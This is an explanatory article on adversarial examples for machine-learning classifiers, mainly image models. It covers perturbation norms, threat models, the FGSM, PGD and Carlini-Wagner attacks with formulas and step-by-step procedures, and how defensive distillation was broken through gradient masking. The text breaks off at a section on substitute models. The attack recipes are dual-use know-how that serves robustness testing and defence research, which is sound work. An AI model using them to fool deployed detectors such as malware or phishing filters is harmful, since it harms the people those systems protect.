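# Adversarial examples for image, text and speech models

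## What an adversarial example is and how attacks are classified

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, while a person would still give the original answer. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) raised or lowered the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007. This is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, measured on the number scale used by GoogLeNet, the image classifier under attack. The change was invisible to the eye, but GoogLeNet, which had labelled the original a panda, labelled the altered copy a gibbon with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues used the network's gradients to calculate whether to raise or lower each value. Random static of the same strength would rarely have fooled the network. Reproductions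 of the paper's figure show the added change as a square of coloured static between the two animals, which is amplified for display, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

Researchers have also built adversarial examples for spam filters, malware detectors, speech recognisers and language models. Some want to stop real attackers, such as spammers who profit from a filter's mistakes. Others use attacks to measure how reliable a system is, because random testing can miss rare faults. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. A deliberate search may find it at once.

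The same paper gives the formal definition that most of the field uses. Given a natural input x, a distance measure D and a small number ε, a changed input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. The difference δ = x′ − x is the perturbation, and ε is the budget, the largest perturbation the attacker may use. Many papers also require that the model classified x correctly. The definition accounts for human judgment only by assuming that a change within the budget never alters the true answer.

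### Scores, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function f that takes d pixel values and returns C scores, one for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so d is 150,528.

The loss, L(f(x), y), is a single number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives y. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01.

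Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead. This gradient is a list of d numbers, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. If the entry for one pixel value is +2, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.02. Changing every value slightly in the direction that raises the loss adds these small effects together.

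A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model receives as one unit. A code point is the number that Unicode, the common standard for encoding text, assigns to a character. For example, the Latin letter "a" is U+0061, and the Cyrillic letter that looks just like it is U+0430.

### Measuring a perturbation

For images, D is nearly always a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single number for their overall size. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists three widely used norms. As an example, a perturbation of a three-pixel grey image, with brightness from 0 to 255, might brighten the first pixel by 3, leave the second unchanged and darken the third by 4.

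| Norm | What it measures | Size of (3, 0, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | the number of values that change | 2 |
| L2 | straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares | √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5 |
| L∞ | the largest change to any single value | 4 |

Papers usually rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, which makes the L∞ norm here 4/255, or about 0.016. This is a standard budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, sets an L∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, it sets budgets of 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2.

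The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow different changes. Shifting all 3,072 values of a picture by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. An attack that shifts only one value, by half its range, fits the L2 budget exactly but exceeds the L∞ budget almost sixteenfold. Anyone who claims that a model is robust therefore has to state both the norm and ε.

### From spam filters to deep networks

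The first adversarial examples were emails. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. A linear filter adds up a fixed weight for each word, so the attacker starts with the words with the largest weights. The attacker misspells those typical of spam and adds those typical of legitimate mail. Filter designers responded by spreading the weight more evenly across words, which forced spammers to change more of each message.

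Many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist attacks better. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, got only 0.025% of the malicious files past a nonlinear version, and attributed this to the nonlinearity. But their attack suited linear models. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper put online in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, tried an attack that also suited nonlinear models. It follows the gradient of the classifier's score towards "harmless", step by step, and stays within a set distance of the original file.

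The detectors in their experiment counted keywords in a PDF, and the attacker could only add keywords, since deleting them might corrupt the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, when it was set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files. An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files and attacking that. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade at first, because their score was almost flat around many malicious files and the gradient was too close to zero to guide the search. When the team added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, the search found adversarial examples it had missed, and evasion rose.

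Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon while trying to understand what deep networks learn, and gave it its name. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its predicted label. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected the background or the object's shape to change. They minimised the L2 norm of a perturbation r to the image x, requiring that the network give x + r a chosen label l and that every pixel value stay between 0 and 1. Because this problem is too hard to solve exactly, they used L-BFGS, a gradient-based optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for label l, and searched for a weighting at which the network output l.

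The changes were almost invisible. AlexNet, then a leading image network, labelled every altered picture in the demonstration an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, or less than two steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Random noise was much less effective in a test on handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations about one-sixteenth as large, made for a particular network, reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

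Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples can transfer, meaning that an example made for one model also fools another. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit data. Examples made for the first network caused an error rate of only 5.9% on the second, but this rose to 43% when the perturbations were enlarged from about 0.06 to 0.1. Random noise of the larger size caused an error rate of 2.7%. At least some of the networks' weaknesses were therefore not specific to one training run.

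### Threat models

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Without limits on changes, an attacker could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon, and the classifier would be right to change its answer.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong answer, as with the ostriches, and is usually harder. An attacker trying to evade a malware detector wants only one kind of error, a malicious file that passes as harmless. Biggio and Roli instead call an attack "error-specific" when it singles out a wrong class, and "targeted" when it singles out particular inputs or users.

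Attacks can be classified by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or not even those. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Attackers rarely know nothing about a model. Anyone attacking a classifier of animal pictures, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and that its training data showed animals.

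Carlini and colleagues defend white-box testing, although it can seem unfair to the defender because attackers often lack the target model's weights. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. They let a defender keep a secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. White-box testing also has a practical advantage, since a model that withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box ones, though the reverse does not follow.

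The budget completes the threat model, and attackers can use it in two ways. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that works, which is a good way to measure how close the nearest error is. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples must be minimal. Someone attacking a filter would use the whole budget to push the score as far into the wrong class as possible, because a small shift in the filter's threshold would catch a file that barely evades it. Biggio and Roli recommend measuring accuracy at a series of increasing budgets, since the model that is more accurate on clean inputs may collapse at a smaller budget.

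Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks first by the stage at which they happen. Evasion happens at deployment, when the attacker changes the inputs. Adversarial examples are evasion attacks, and Szegedy and colleagues made theirs without tampering with any training data. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker tampers with the training data, their labels or the model itself. A backdoor attack can need both: the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later includes the same pattern in an input to trigger the error. The distinction matters to a defender because clean training data offer no protection against evasion.

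### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that a model gets right. True robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known, even for networks with a single layer. Evaluators therefore run attacks instead, and "robust accuracy" in published results means the share of inputs that the model still gets right under the strongest attack tried.

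Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper bound on the true value, because a weak attack can fail on images that are vulnerable. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly and an attack breaks 300 of those. Its measured robust accuracy is 60%. If a second attack breaks another 50, the figure drops to 55%. No further attack can raise it, since each success proves that an image is vulnerable. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer, though this bound is often far below the true value.

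*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) re-tested more than 50 models from 35 published defences with four attacks, counting an image as broken if any of them succeeded. In a review of such evaluations, *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) reports that robust accuracy was lower than the defenders' own figure in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

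### What a person notices

The changes to the panda image can fairly be called imperceptible, because there are thousands of them and each is tiny. The smallest possible change to text is one character, and a reader can see a swapped letter or a replaced word, so the attacker has to preserve the meaning rather than the appearance. Unicode allows an exception, because text with different code points can look exactly the same on the screen.

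A sound waveform, like an image, is a long list of numbers that an attacker can adjust finely. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack in which Carlini and Wagner made a recording that was very similar to the original but that a speech recogniser transcribed as whatever text they chose. Even a numerically large change can be inaudible, because a loud sound hides a quieter one near it in pitch and people cannot hear ultrasound at any ordinary volume.

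Even for images, a norm only approximates perception. People can notice a change that the norm measures as small, and miss one that it measures as large. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation or shift, which people barely notice but which produces a large distance in any of these norms. Real attackers take advantage of changes like these. Vassilev and colleagues describe 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing websites had marked as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation.

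A perturbation with a small norm can also change what an image shows, for instance by removing an important edge. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) measured this effect on CIFAR-10. The study's best model classified 7,371 of 10,000 adversarial images correctly. Three people and GPT-4, a multimodal language model, then examined the 2,629 images that the model got wrong. Based on their answers, the researchers judged 727 of these invalid because the perturbation had spoiled the image itself. Assuming that people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy was about 90%. The panel was too small for the exact figure to be reliable, but a perfect score on this benchmark would require a model to recover labels that people cannot determine from the images.

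Some researchers have replaced the norm with a learned measure. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS, which passes both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal activations. This distance tracks human judgements of similarity well. However, LPIPS may also be vulnerable to adversarial examples because it relies on a neural network, and *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) examines whether imperceptible perturbations can change its similarity ratings.

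Norms remain the standard mainly because they are exact and easy to compute. Carlini and colleagues concede that norms match real threats poorly and that passing a norm-based test does not imply safety in practice. They still defend using norms because a model that fails under small, precisely limited perturbations will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

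## Gradient attacks on image classifiers: FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner

Three white-box gradient attacks became standard between 2014 and 2017. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value once, by the maximum amount allowed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes many smaller changes within the same limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit and searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the model output a wrong label chosen by the attacker.

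### The best perturbation for a linear score

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM from a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds the results. Its score for an image x is w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score to w·x + w·δ, so the attacker only has to make w·δ as large as possible.

Under an L∞ budget, each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others are. The attacker therefore raises the score most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative, which gives δ = ε·sign(w). Each value then adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, for a total of εmn, where m is the mean absolute weight and n is the number of values.

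The L∞ norm of this perturbation is ε regardless of the number of values n in the image, but the change in the score grows in proportion to n. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If m is 0.01 and ε is 8/255, each value moves the score by about 0.0003, but together they move it by about 0.96, which is enough to change the classification of any picture whose score was within 0.96 of the threshold.

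If the attacker instead raises or lowers each value by ε at random, about half of the changes push the score the wrong way, and most of the effect cancels out. When all the weights have the same size, the typical change in the score (the standard deviation) is εm√n, or about 0.017, which is roughly 55 times smaller. The ratio is √n, so it rises to 388 for a photograph with 150,528 values. This is why random noise does little harm at strengths where a calculated perturbation nearly always works.

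Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. The model misclassified 1.6% of the unchanged digits and 99% of the altered ones. For a linear model the method is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within the budget does more damage. It also gives the same pattern for every 3 and the reverse of that pattern for every 7. People see no connection between the pattern and either digit.

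The budget in this test was 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, about eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. People can still read the digits because nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank paper, and the two are easy to tell apart even after a shift of a quarter of the range.

### FGSM on deep networks

The loss of a deep network is not a linear function of the image, but over a short enough distance it behaves like one. If g is the gradient of the loss at x, then

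L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ.

This has the same form as the linear score, with g in place of w, so the best perturbation under the approximation is ε·sign(g). FGSM adds it to the image:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

The attack keeps only the sign of each gradient entry because the L∞ norm lets every value change by the full budget, however much it influences the loss. Under an L2 budget, the best step would follow the gradient, scaled to length ε. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong label and subtracts the sign of its gradient, which makes that label more likely.

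FGSM needs only one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient, whereas Szegedy and colleagues' earlier method ran a full optimisation for every image. Goodfellow and colleagues expected FGSM to work because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train.

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM caused a softmax classifier, which computes one linear score per class, to misclassify 99.9% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified somewhat fewer (89.4%) but with a higher average confidence (97.6%). A maxout network for CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1, although this ε applies to rescaled pixel values and is not directly comparable with 8/255.

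### Why smaller steps find more

The linear approximation holds only near the original image, but FGSM moves as far from it as the budget allows. For example, suppose the input is a single value, the loss at perturbation δ is L(δ) = δ − 3δ², and the budget ε is 0.5. At δ = 0 the loss is 0 and its slope is +1, so FGSM moves up by the full budget to δ = 0.5. This step is in the right direction but overshoots the peak, and the loss falls to 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25.

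An attacker who moves by 0.1 at a time and recomputes the slope after each step does better. The first step reaches δ = 0.1, where the loss is 0.07 and the slope is still positive. The second reaches δ = 0.2, where the loss is 0.08. The slope there is negative, so the third step goes back to 0.1, and the attack then alternates between these two points. The loss peaks at δ = 1/6, where it is about 0.083.

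Because of this alternation, the attacker should keep the best point found, since the last one may be worse. In *AttackBench*, a comparison of 102 implementations of gradient attacks, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note that many existing programs return only the last point. Shrinking the steps as the attack goes on also helps, since steps of 0.1 can never land on 1/6. None of the top-ranked attacks in the comparison used a fixed step size.

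### PGD step by step

Biggio and colleagues' 2013 attack on PDF detectors followed a gradient in small steps, and in 2016 Kurakin and colleagues proposed repeating the signed step of FGSM. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the repeated version, with a random start, the usual test of robustness.

1. Choose a random number between −ε and ε for each pixel value and add it to the image.
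2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a step size α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry.
4. If a value is now more than ε from the original, set it to the nearest value within the budget. If it is below 0 or above 1, set it to 0 or 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Start again from other random points, and count the image as broken if any run ends in a wrong answer.

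The fourth step is the "projection" in the method's name. Suppose that a pixel value was 0.40 in the original and ε is 0.03, so that it may range from 0.37 to 0.43. If a step takes it to 0.44, the projection puts it back to 0.43. For an L2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε. Written as one formula, with Π for the projection, each round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))).

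The steps must add up to enough distance to reach any part of the permitted region. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, with 20 steps in their hardest test. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, with three random starts on small images of clothing. Those steps total five times the budget, which is more than enough to cross the permitted range for each pixel value, since that range is twice the budget wide. The loss levelled off before the twentieth step.

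Mądry and colleagues measured how much difference the extra steps make. They attacked three copies of a large CIFAR-10 network, one trained normally and two trained on adversarial examples. The table gives the share of test images each copy classified correctly.

| Training | Unchanged pictures | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
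| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

An attack with seven smaller steps fooled the second network on every picture, though the network would have seemed almost perfectly robust in a test that used only FGSM. It was even more accurate on FGSM examples than on unchanged pictures, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the traces of that attack.

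Mądry and colleagues give another example of a misleading FGSM test. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which was possible only because the attack was weak. An attacker who may shift each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, from which no classifier could recover the label.

### What many random starts reveal

A deep network's loss can have many peaks within the budget, and an attack that climbs from a single starting point may end on a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested how serious this problem is by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising.

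The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers far above the rest. However, the runs had found more than one peak. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the directions to them from the original image were nearly at right angles to each other. On a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. So there were many different adversarial examples around each image, and nearly all of them raised the network's loss by about the same amount.

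From this they conjectured that no other attack that uses gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks than PGD does. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary (first-order attacks use gradients but not curvature). If the conjecture is right, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every first-order attack. They acknowledged that a few isolated, much higher peaks might exist, since even 100,000 starts cover very little of a space with thousands of dimensions. The conjecture also assumes that the network has gradients the attacker can use.

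Restarts still lower measured robust accuracy, even though the runs end at similar losses. On an MNIST network trained on PGD examples, accuracy was 93.2% after a single 40-step run, 90.4% when taking the worst of 20 such runs, and 89.3% when each of the 20 runs was lengthened to 100 steps. This is probably because a slightly higher loss is enough to change the predicted class of an image close to the boundary between two classes.

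Recent work uses extra runs mainly as a check. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a training method, tests its CIFAR-10 models with 40 steps and five restarts. More steps or restarts lowered robust accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the attack had already broken nearly all the images it could. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares image models built on two kinds of attention, the mechanism a network uses to weigh parts of its input against each other. Three random starts per image raised the attack's success on all the models but did not change which kind of attention was more vulnerable.

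How an attack progresses is a less reliable guide to a model's robustness than its result. Durgule recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images per model. The average loss rose in much the same way for adversarially trained models with very different robust accuracies, and the gradient direction was about equally steady from step to step. The number of steps before the first misclassification distinguished the models more clearly.

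PGD remains the default attack for images. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it arguably the most widely used and powerful first-order attack.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD take ε as given and try to do as much damage as possible within it. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to Szegedy and colleagues' problem of finding the smallest perturbation that makes the network output a chosen label t. A gradient method cannot handle the condition "the label must be t" directly, because the label stays the same as the image changes and then jumps. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a penalty f that falls smoothly and reaches zero when the network outputs t. For the L2 norm, the attack minimises

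‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ),

with every pixel value of x + δ between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the perturbation small, the second pushes the image towards the target label, and the constant c sets the balance between them.

#### The margin loss

Szegedy and colleagues had used cross-entropy for the penalty. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates and chose one that uses the network's raw scores, or logits. These are the numbers that the network computes just before softmax, the final function that turns scores into probabilities. If Zᵢ is the raw score of class i, the penalty is

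f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ : i ≠ t} − Zₜ, −κ ).

The inner part is the margin by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the target's score. If the raw scores are 6.0 for cat, 4.5 for dog and 1.0 for frog, and the target is dog, the margin is 1.5. It falls to zero when dog's score equals cat's. With κ = 0, the penalty stops falling at that point, so the rest of the search can go toward making the perturbation smaller. With κ = 5, the penalty keeps falling until dog's score is 5 higher than any other, which gives an adversarial example that the network misclassifies with more confidence.

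On MNIST, with random targets, attacks using the margin loss always succeeded, with an average L2 perturbation of 3.47. Attacks using cross-entropy also always succeeded, but their perturbations averaged 4.35. Three other candidate losses, which used probabilities instead of raw scores, produced an adversarial example in only 44% to 55% of cases.

Carlini and Wagner explain the difference by how the target's raw score and probability change along a straight line from the original image to the adversarial example. The raw score rises almost evenly, while the probability stays close to zero for a long time and then rises sharply. For a loss that depends on the probability, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, roughly half a million times larger. The constant c therefore has to be huge for the search to leave the starting point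 at all. Once it has left, the same c drives it quickly towards the target label, with too little weight on keeping the perturbation small.

#### Keeping pixel values valid

PGD deals with the limits on brightness by clipping. Carlini and Wagner wanted to use Adam, a gradient optimiser that carries momentum over from earlier steps, and clipping interferes with it because it moves the image without the optimiser's knowledge. They therefore wrote each pixel value as

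xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(uᵢ) + 1)

and let the optimiser adjust u. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that always lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1. For example, u = 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, and u = 2 gives about 0.98. The optimiser can move u as far as it likes and the image stays valid.

The change of variables is the best-known feature of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but it made little difference to the results. With the margin loss and random targets, the average perturbation was 3.47 with the change of variables and 3.41 with ordinary projection. It was 4.11 with a third method, which clips inside the loss function, because the search can get stuck where clipping makes the gradient zero.

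#### Choosing the constant

If c is too small, the attack leaves the image almost unchanged and the label does not flip. If c is too large, the label flips but the perturbation is bigger than necessary. In an MNIST test, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, though the perturbations grew as c increased. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to look for the smallest c that works, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. The resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best one for any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

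To compare loss functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image and ran Adam for 10,000 steps at each value, or 200,000 steps in total. Most of these steps were a precaution, since 1,000 per value usually came within 5% of the best result. They then rounded each pixel to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store. Rounding can undo such a small perturbation, and when it did, they changed pixel values one at a time until the attack worked again.

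#### Versions for the other norms

The L0 norm has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner use their L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, they find the pixel whose change contributes least to the result and fix it at its original value. They repeat this until the attack fails with the remaining pixels. On ImageNet photographs with 89,401 pixels, the attack reached a random target label by changing an average of 410 pixels.

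The L∞ norm causes a different problem because it depends only on the largest change to any pixel. As gradient descent reduces that change, another grows to replace it, so the search oscillates. The L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack therefore penalises every change above a threshold. It lowers the threshold by a tenth after each success and stops at the first failure.

### Defensive distillation

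Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to test a defence proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015). The defence adapts distillation, a method for training a small network to imitate a large one. The small network learns from the large one's probabilities, which carry more information than plain labels. For an image of a 7, these probabilities might be 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".

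Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same size. It divides the raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before softmax turns them into probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains the first network at a high temperature, uses it to label the training images with probabilities, and trains the second network on those labels at the same temperature. The defender sets T back to 1 when the second network goes into use.

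Papernot and colleagues reasoned that a small perturbation can change the output a lot when gradients are large, so a defence should shrink the gradients. Distillation reduced them by a factor of up to 10³⁰. It also cut the success rate of a targeted attack that changes a few pixels at a time from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner traced the tiny gradients to the change of temperature. During training, the network must produce raw scores about T times larger than usual to offset the division by T. When T goes back to 1, the division stops but the large scores remain. In their distilled network, with T = 100, the absolute values of the raw scores added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network.

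In the earlier example, raw scores of 6.0, 4.5 and 1.0 for cat, dog and frog give probabilities of about 81%, 18% and 1%. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives 600, 450 and 100, and the probability of dog falls to about 10⁻⁶⁵. Networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent a value this small, so it is rounded to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so an attack that relies on it has no direction to follow. But the scaling does not change the order of the classes or the boundary between cat and dog.

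The Carlini-Wagner attack avoids the problem because its margin loss uses the raw scores before softmax. It succeeded on every image tested, on both distilled networks and under all three norms. The defence did raise the average L2 perturbation for random targets, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is proportionally large, but 0.60 is still a small change.

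Raising the temperature had seemed to increase protection. The older attack's success rate on MNIST was 91% at a temperature of 1, 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. Carlini and Wagner saw the same decline when they repeated the experiment with that attack. With their own L2 attack, the temperature had no measurable effect on the size of the perturbation needed.

Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, with κ set high so that it misclassified them confidently, and then passed them to the distilled network. Nearly all of them transferred at κ = 40, whereas κ = 20 was enough for transfer between two ordinary networks.

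Some older attacks, including Szegedy and colleagues' method, work again if the attacker undoes the change of temperature by dividing the raw scores by T before softmax. FGSM still fails after this correction, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that defensive distillation can be considered a form of gradient masking. Such a defence hides the useful gradients, so weak attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. Flat scores had protected neural networks in a similar way in the 2013 PDF experiments.

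### Cost, perturbation size and purpose

Carlini and Wagner compared their L∞ attack with FGSM and with repeated signed steps, which amount to PGD without the random start. For both older methods, they searched for the smallest ε that worked. The table shows the average L∞ perturbation across successful attempts to reach a random target label, with the success rate in brackets.

| Images | FGSM | Repeated signed steps | Carlini-Wagner |
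|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.26 (42%) | 0.19 (100%) | 0.16 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.029 (51%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) |
| ImageNet | 0.064 (2%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.006 (100%) |

A single step seldom produces one particular label out of a thousand. When any wrong label counted as a success, all three methods needed the same average perturbation on ImageNet, 0.004, or about one brightness level. The slower methods therefore have the largest advantage in targeted attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack was only slightly better than repeated signed steps on CIFAR-10, but its advantage was larger on ImageNet.

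It took about ten times as long to run as repeated signed steps. Carlini and Wagner report that no attack took more than a few minutes per image, so the running time would hardly deter an attacker with one image to change. It matters much more to a researcher who has to attack thousands of images or attack each training image repeatedly.

Cinà and colleagues compared the methods under the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They scored each implementation by how close its perturbations came to the smallest found by any attack, with 100% for a perfect match. To make FGSM and PGD comparable with attacks that minimise the perturbation, they ran both at a series of budgets, doubling or halving ε until they had bracketed the smallest value that worked and then narrowing the range.

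In a test on five CIFAR-10 models under the L∞ norm, with each attack limited to 2,000 passes, PGD scored above 90%, FGSM 62.9% and the Carlini-Wagner attack 62.5%. FGSM finished in 8 seconds, PGD in 282 and Carlini-Wagner in 2,314. The limit put Carlini-Wagner at a disadvantage because it normally takes thousands of steps for each value of c, and the implementations tested also made two backward passes where one would be enough. Its score is therefore evidence that the attack is inefficient, not that it would fail if run to completion. Newer attacks still found smaller perturbations within the same limit.

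The Carlini-Wagner attack's loss function has lasted better than its search procedure. Cinà and colleagues ran two implementations of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on ImageNet models. Under the L∞ norm, one scored 97% and the other 39.1%. They observed that the better one used a loss that compares raw class scores, as Carlini and Wagner's does, while the other used cross-entropy. The choice of loss made little difference on Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, where 30 steps with the Carlini-Wagner loss left accuracy at 46.8% and 20 steps with cross-entropy left it at 45.8%.

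FGSM is now useful mainly when speed matters, as in a quick first check or in training that needs a new adversarial example for every image. A network that fails under FGSM is certainly vulnerable, but passing is only weak evidence of robustness. PGD suits testing a claim about a stated budget ε, such as accuracy at ε = 8/255, and AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind most current leaderboard figures, includes versions of it. Attacks that minimise the perturbation, such as Carlini and Wagner's, measure the distance from each image to the nearest error they can find. After one run over a test set, the evaluator can get the robust accuracy at any budget by counting the images whose distance is greater than ε.

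Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* that this makes minimum-perturbation attacks the better basis for comparing defences. They combine attacks from a pool of seven, with newer methods in place of Carlini and Wagner's. One of the seven is a version of APGD that tightens the perturbation budget after each success and loosens it after each failure. With 12,000 passes per image, the combinations came at least as close as AutoAttack to the smallest known perturbations on 12 of 13 models under the L2 norm and 10 of 13 under L∞.

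The budget also affected which defences looked best. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget for 20 CIFAR-10 defences, 17 of them moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. One defence beat another at the standard budget of 0.5 but fell behind it at larger budgets.

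## Attacks without the model's gradients, and attacks on printed objects

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack all need gradients, which only someone with the model's weights can compute. Companies that run classifiers online usually keep the weights private and return only a label for each uploaded picture, sometimes with a score for each class. An attacker without the weights can make the perturbation on a different model and hope that it also fools the target, or can send the target many slightly different pictures and work out from its outputs which changes help.

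### Training a substitute model

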